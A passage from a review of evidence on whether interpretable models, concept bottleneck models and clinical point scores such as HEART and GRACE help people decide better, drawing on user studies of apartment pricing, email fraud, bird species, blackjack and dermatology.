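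None of these projects tests SLIM on concepts that a neural network has learned to recognize, so its accuracy with such concepts is unknown. The clock-drawing study used SLIM with features that a program measured, while QPM combined discrete optimization with learned features that have no reliable names. Skin cancer would be a suitable test because SLIM chooses between two classes and the seven checklist findings already have names and expert labels. Researchers could fit one table to the network's findings and another to the experts', then compare both with the original checklist on new patients.

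## Whether people judge better with a readable model

A readable model could help its users predict its output for a new case, judge better when to follow it, or notice its mistakes. Experiments need to measure these abilities separately because they don't always go together. For example, a nurse could add up a patient's points perfectly and still accept a total that ignores something important. Results from members of the public may not hold for specialists, who can draw on knowledge that isn't in the model.

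### Apartment prices with visible and hidden coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 lay participants in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood with the help of a linear regression. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight. Only half of each group saw the model's coefficients. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

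The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-input model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. They only had to remember that it added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The eight-input model with visible coefficients was the hardest to predict, behind even the models with hidden coefficients.

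Being able to predict the small model did not help people use it better. On the ten typical apartments, the model was more accurate on average than the participants, who would have done better to copy it. Yet people with the small visible model departed from its predictions as much as people with the large hidden model departed from theirs, even though they said they were slightly more confident in it, by 0.25 on a five-point scale.

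The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. On the other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants without any model gave the best estimates, and those with visible coefficients gave the worst. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

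Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The coefficients may have given people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. Anchoring, or sticking too closely to a number they had just written down, may also have made people who predicted the model well worse at correcting it. Those who saw the coefficients correctly guessed that the model's prediction would be very high, and this guess was still on the screen when they estimated the price. Those with a hidden model wrongly assumed that it would allow for the layout, so they guessed lower and had a more sensible number in front of them.

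In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they saw a model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. This design also allowed the researchers to measure how far people moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one. Attributing the predictions to a human expert also made no clear difference.

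In the fourth experiment, 800 people no longer had to guess the model's prediction. Seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. The disadvantage almost disappeared when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits the idea that the coefficients had distracted people, although the message also told them to take the layout into account. The researchers caution that they tested only one kind of model in one domain.

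### Lay users and concept predictions

A concept bottleneck model lets users change a concept and see whether the answer changes. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 lay participants. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 distinguished two species of sparrow. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Every participant judged ten cases, chosen so that the model was right on eight of them.

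| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the answer. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw fixed concepts still judged correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. The bird study found no such advantage. The email result also differs from the apartment experiments, perhaps because six yes-or-no concepts are easier to compare with an email than coefficients are with an apartment.

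About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. The people who did change concepts may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable gain on emails.

In the simulated corrections by Koh and colleagues, every replacement came from the recorded labels. Real users missed most of the wrong concepts and changed some correct ones. The study doesn't report what share of the changes were mistaken, but the published rates allow an estimate for a model that gets one or two of its six concepts wrong:

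| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that users changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concepts that users changed | 9% | 5% |
| Estimated share of changes that were mistaken, one concept wrong | 67% | 43% |
| Estimated share of changes that were mistaken, two concepts wrong | 45% | 23% |

Even a low rate of mistaken changes adds up, because most of the displayed concepts are correct. If an email had one wrong concept and five correct ones, users would on average fix 0.22 wrong concepts and spoil 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 correct ones. Some of the mistaken changes were probably experiments, since the instructions invited people to explore how their changes affected the answer. Others may reflect disagreement about the labels. When two of the researchers labeled the concepts, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% of those for emails. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*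 (2023) suggests that training a model on uncertain concept labels may help it handle corrections from people who are unsure.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a network. Showing the network's concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of best moves from 85% to 91% with an accurate network and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. Of the 52 players who could change concepts, 23 did so, and they did not play significantly better than the others. With about 13 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

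### Doctors and explained diagnoses

Furby and colleagues also tested 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology, who each diagnosed ten skin images. All could change the network's concepts, and seven did. Their changes mostly made the list of concepts more accurate but did not generally improve the network's diagnoses. The doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, and the others 78.0%.

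Doctors agreed with the network's original diagnosis 66% of the time on images where they changed a concept and 82% of the time on the others. The network was right about 70% of the images, so the researchers infer that changing concepts helped doctors trust it to the right degree. But doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

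A larger study used a network with one head for the diagnosis and another for visible characteristics of the skin. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from moles in 16 images. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the network's diagnosis, and later saw the same images with an explanation that named a characteristic and marked where it was. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

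Because the explanations always came second, some of the gain could be due to seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely and cite research showing that doctors have limited memory for medical images. But a second look could help even a doctor who doesn't remember the first. The result also doesn't show whether the network's diagnosis depended on the characteristics it named.

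In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the gain from explanations was not statistically significant. That system showed every characteristic it predicted, including doubtful ones, while the newer system showed only its highest-confidence predictions. The researchers think the longer list may have confused people, which is similar to the overload explanation for the apartment experiments.

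Explanations added little in a small study of ultrasound scans. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports that ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses with an average error of 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with a model's predictions. Adding explanations reduced the error to 14.3 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Clinicians often like concept explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports that participants in the largest of six studies judged them useful in 75% of cases. Such ratings are weak evidence of better decisions. In the apartment experiments, people's confidence in the small model rose but their estimates did not change. The review also covers a study of seven radiologists, which found positive results for scoring accuracy on prostate scans with interactive concept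 explanations.

### When doctors override a point score

Doctors use point scores every day, so hospital records can show when a doctor departs from one. The HEART score for chest pain gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein in the blood that indicates heart damage. A total below 4 means low risk, and doctors often send these patients home.

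Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, examined 33,392 low-risk patients at six American emergency departments. Doctors overrode the score and admitted 2,101 of them (6.3%). The researchers counted deaths, heart attacks and procedures to restore blood flow to the heart within 30 days:

| | Admitted despite low score | Sent home |
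|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,101 | 31,291 |
| Deaths | 10 (0.48%) | 20 (0.06%) |
| Heart attacks | 1 (0.05%) | 11 (0.04%) |
| Procedures | 29 (1.38%) | 49 (0.16%) |
| Total | 40 (1.90%) | 80 (0.26%) |

The admitted patients had about seven times as many events per person as those sent home. After adjustment for the score, age, two chronic diseases and other factors, their odds of an event were still about five times as high. The doctors therefore seem to have recognized some patients whose scores were too low. But two thirds of all the events happened to patients they had sent home.

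The comparison probably overstates the doctors' skill, because admitted patients get more tests, which can lead to more procedures, and the hospital is more likely to record their outcomes. Heart attacks were equally rare in both groups. The difference in deaths is harder to explain by extra testing, although the records don't show which deaths were heart-related.

A readable score may have helped here, because doctors can see where the points come from. A total of 3 can come from several mild risk factors, or from a very high troponin level, worth 2 points, plus one other point. Doctors admitted 19 of the 21 low-risk patients with 2 points for troponin. But they would have known the troponin result anyway, and the study had no comparison group that used an opaque score.

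Trials provide better evidence about whether scores improve care. The review *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* lists two large randomized trials of GRACE, a risk score for heart attacks and related emergencies. In one, with 2,318 patients, doctors who used the score chose invasive treatment more often, but their patients did no better over 12 months. The other, *Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital* (Gale, Stocken and colleagues, 2023), had 3,050 patients and found no improvement in treatment or outcomes. A trial of a heart failure score had a more favorable result.

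*Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* found that early warning scores did not clearly outperform clinicians' own assessments of arriving patients. All these studies concern the value of having a score, and none compares a readable score with an equally accurate opaque one.

### Finding faults before a model is in use

Designers and auditors may benefit from a readable model even if doctors at the bedside don't. They have time to study the whole model before anyone relies on it and to look for rules that make no sense, such as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

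The apartment experiments contain an example of this benefit. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw that their model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they knew which apartments would expose its weakness. Although seeing the coefficients hampered the participants, it helped the researchers design the test, which they note would have been harder with an opaque model.

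Most of the evidence consists of similar cases, such as the chest pain pattern that Caruana and colleagues found and the fault that Wong and colleagues found in the abuse detector. These cases show that experts can find serious faults by reading a model, but not how many faults they miss or how many they would have found in an opaque model with other tools.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a controlled experiment in which lay online workers had to detect a fault in how the data handled missing values. Workers who saw only predictions were right 41% of the time. Those who saw a generalized additive model, which has readable curves, did better. So did those who saw explanations from SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, but not those who saw explanations from LIME, which imitates a model near one case with a simpler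 one. Because SHAP also works on opaque models, the experiment supports giving people useful information about a model when they look for faults, but not the claim that the model itself has to be readable. An earlier study gave data scientists a similar task, but neither experiment tested whether doctors can find a medically wrong rule such as the one about asthma.
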